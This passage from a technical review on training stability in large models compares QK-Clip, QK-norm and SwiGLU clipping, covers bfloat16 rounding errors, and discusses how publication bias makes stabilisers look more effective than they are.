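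Learning rate may explain why Kimi K2 trained stably with QK-Clip when other studies found the method unstable. Anson and Aitchison saw it fail in models of about 1 billion parameters, also trained with Muon, but only at the highest learning rate they tried. Kimi K2 trained at an ordinary rate, where logits grow more slowly between corrections. Its record is good evidence that QK-Clip is compatible with a stable run at that scale, but much weaker evidence about how QK-Clip would behave at a higher rate or whether the run would have spiked without it.

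*DriveZero* (2026) also reported favourable results with QK-Clip, using a threshold of 1,000 in a vision model for self-driving cars. Compared with a run without QK-Clip, which had loss spikes, the run with it was smoother and reached a lower loss later in training.

QK-Clip also made the finished driving model easier to run in 16-bit arithmetic, an advantage that training loss alone would not show. With QK-norm, whose bound on query-key scores loosens if its learned multipliers grow, the largest score was 5,125, and the outputs in 16 and 32 bits differed by 0.032 on average. With QK-Clip, the largest score was 995 and the average difference was 0.004.

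Clipping queries and keys can rescue a run that is already failing. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studied attention layers that collapse in low-precision arithmetic, and compared several responses to the same alarm at the same step. Clipping the queries and keys restored healthy training with both seeds tested, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Changing how the softmax handled its largest score left the two runs stuck at losses of 6.45 and 8.07.

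Capping the scores inside the softmax also worked, but only when the cap reduced the gradient to the queries and keys as well. Success depended on whether the fix affected the weights that produced the large scores. The same may be true of rollbacks, which restore those weights to an earlier state without changing what made them grow.

### A limit added halfway through

*InfiX-V1* (2026) comes closest to comparing a large run with and without its fix. Training of this sparse model began with no limit on the activations in its SwiGLU units. After clear loss spikes, the developers found extreme activations in the experts of the last few layers and began clipping them partway through training. The loss rose briefly, then fell quickly and eventually dropped below that of a run that continued without clipping.

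The brief rise makes sense, because the network had learned to rely on the values that the clip removed. A developer who judged the change by its first few steps would have reversed it. The later result suggests that the limit did no lasting harm and may have improved the model by preventing further damage. This is a single comparison in a run that was already unstable, so it doesn't show that clipping improves a model that is training stably. It gives some support to DeepSeek-V4's claim, made without figures, that similar clamps did no harm.

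The InfiX-V1 team traced its other spikes mainly to rounding. Computing position information in bfloat16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. The router scores were similarly sensitive to rounding, as in ST-MoE.

A less obvious error affected the counts of tokens sent to each expert, which the program used to balance the load. Bfloat16 cannot represent every whole number above 256, so a counter that adds one token at a time would get stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Like the correction to Marin's faulty multi-chip calculation, higher precision fixes such an error without restraining learning.

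### What current recipes share

Recent large models combine loose limits on the whole gradient with tighter limits on particular parts of the network.

| Model | Main safeguards | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | Cosine decay, tuned weight decay | Mostly early spikes, rollbacks for wide ones |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Clipping at 1.0, β₂ of 0.95 | Spikes throughout, 40 rollbacks |
| MAI-Base-1 | QK-norm, clipping at 1.0, 32-bit scores | Early spikes that recovered without intervention |
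| Kimi K2 | QK-Clip | No loss spikes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Clamped SwiGLU, temporary change to routing | Notable instability, automatic rollbacks |
| InfiX-V1 | Clipped SwiGLU, added mid-run | Spikes, then a lower loss than without clipping |
| Marin 535B | QK-norm, gated attention, z-loss | Finished 18 trillion tokens |

Dial describes a version of QK-norm in the Marin model that avoids the weakness seen in the driving model. Its multiplier is fixed at 1.3, so training cannot raise it. The Marin model also normalises its embeddings and adds gates to its normalisation layers.

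The clearest difference from OPT-175B is that the K2-V2, K2-Horizon and MAI-Base-1 teams did not permanently lower the learning rate in response to spikes. They chose the peak learning rate in advance, from small-scale experiments or earlier models, and relied on other safeguards or on rollbacks when the loss jumped. This fits the experimental evidence that a deep cut in the rate is one of the more damaging remedies, although these teams may have had fewer failures that required one.

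The popularity of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works. If 90% of large runs clip gradients at 1.0 and clipping makes no difference, about 90% of the successful runs will still have used it. To tell whether clipping helps, one would also need to know what the failed runs used, and companies rarely publish those runs. *YuLan-Mini* (2024), the report on a small open model, notes that companies often don't disclose core technical details even when they release their models.

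Published reports probably make stabilisers look safer and more effective than they are. They are unlikely to include runs that a stabiliser failed to save, or runs that finished smoothly but produced a disappointing model, which are the ones that would reveal serious harm to quality. Developers also copy one another's recipes, so ten models with QK-norm are weaker evidence that it was needed than ten independent decisions would be.

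The same selection happens inside a single run, because a published loss curve usually joins together only the stretches of training that led to the final model. In phase 1 of the K2-Horizon flagship, 69% of the spikes happened in stretches that the team later discarded, so the final curve would have left them out. *K2-Horizon* counts the discarded spikes and comes with public training logs, so its flagship looks less stable than models whose developers published only the final curve.
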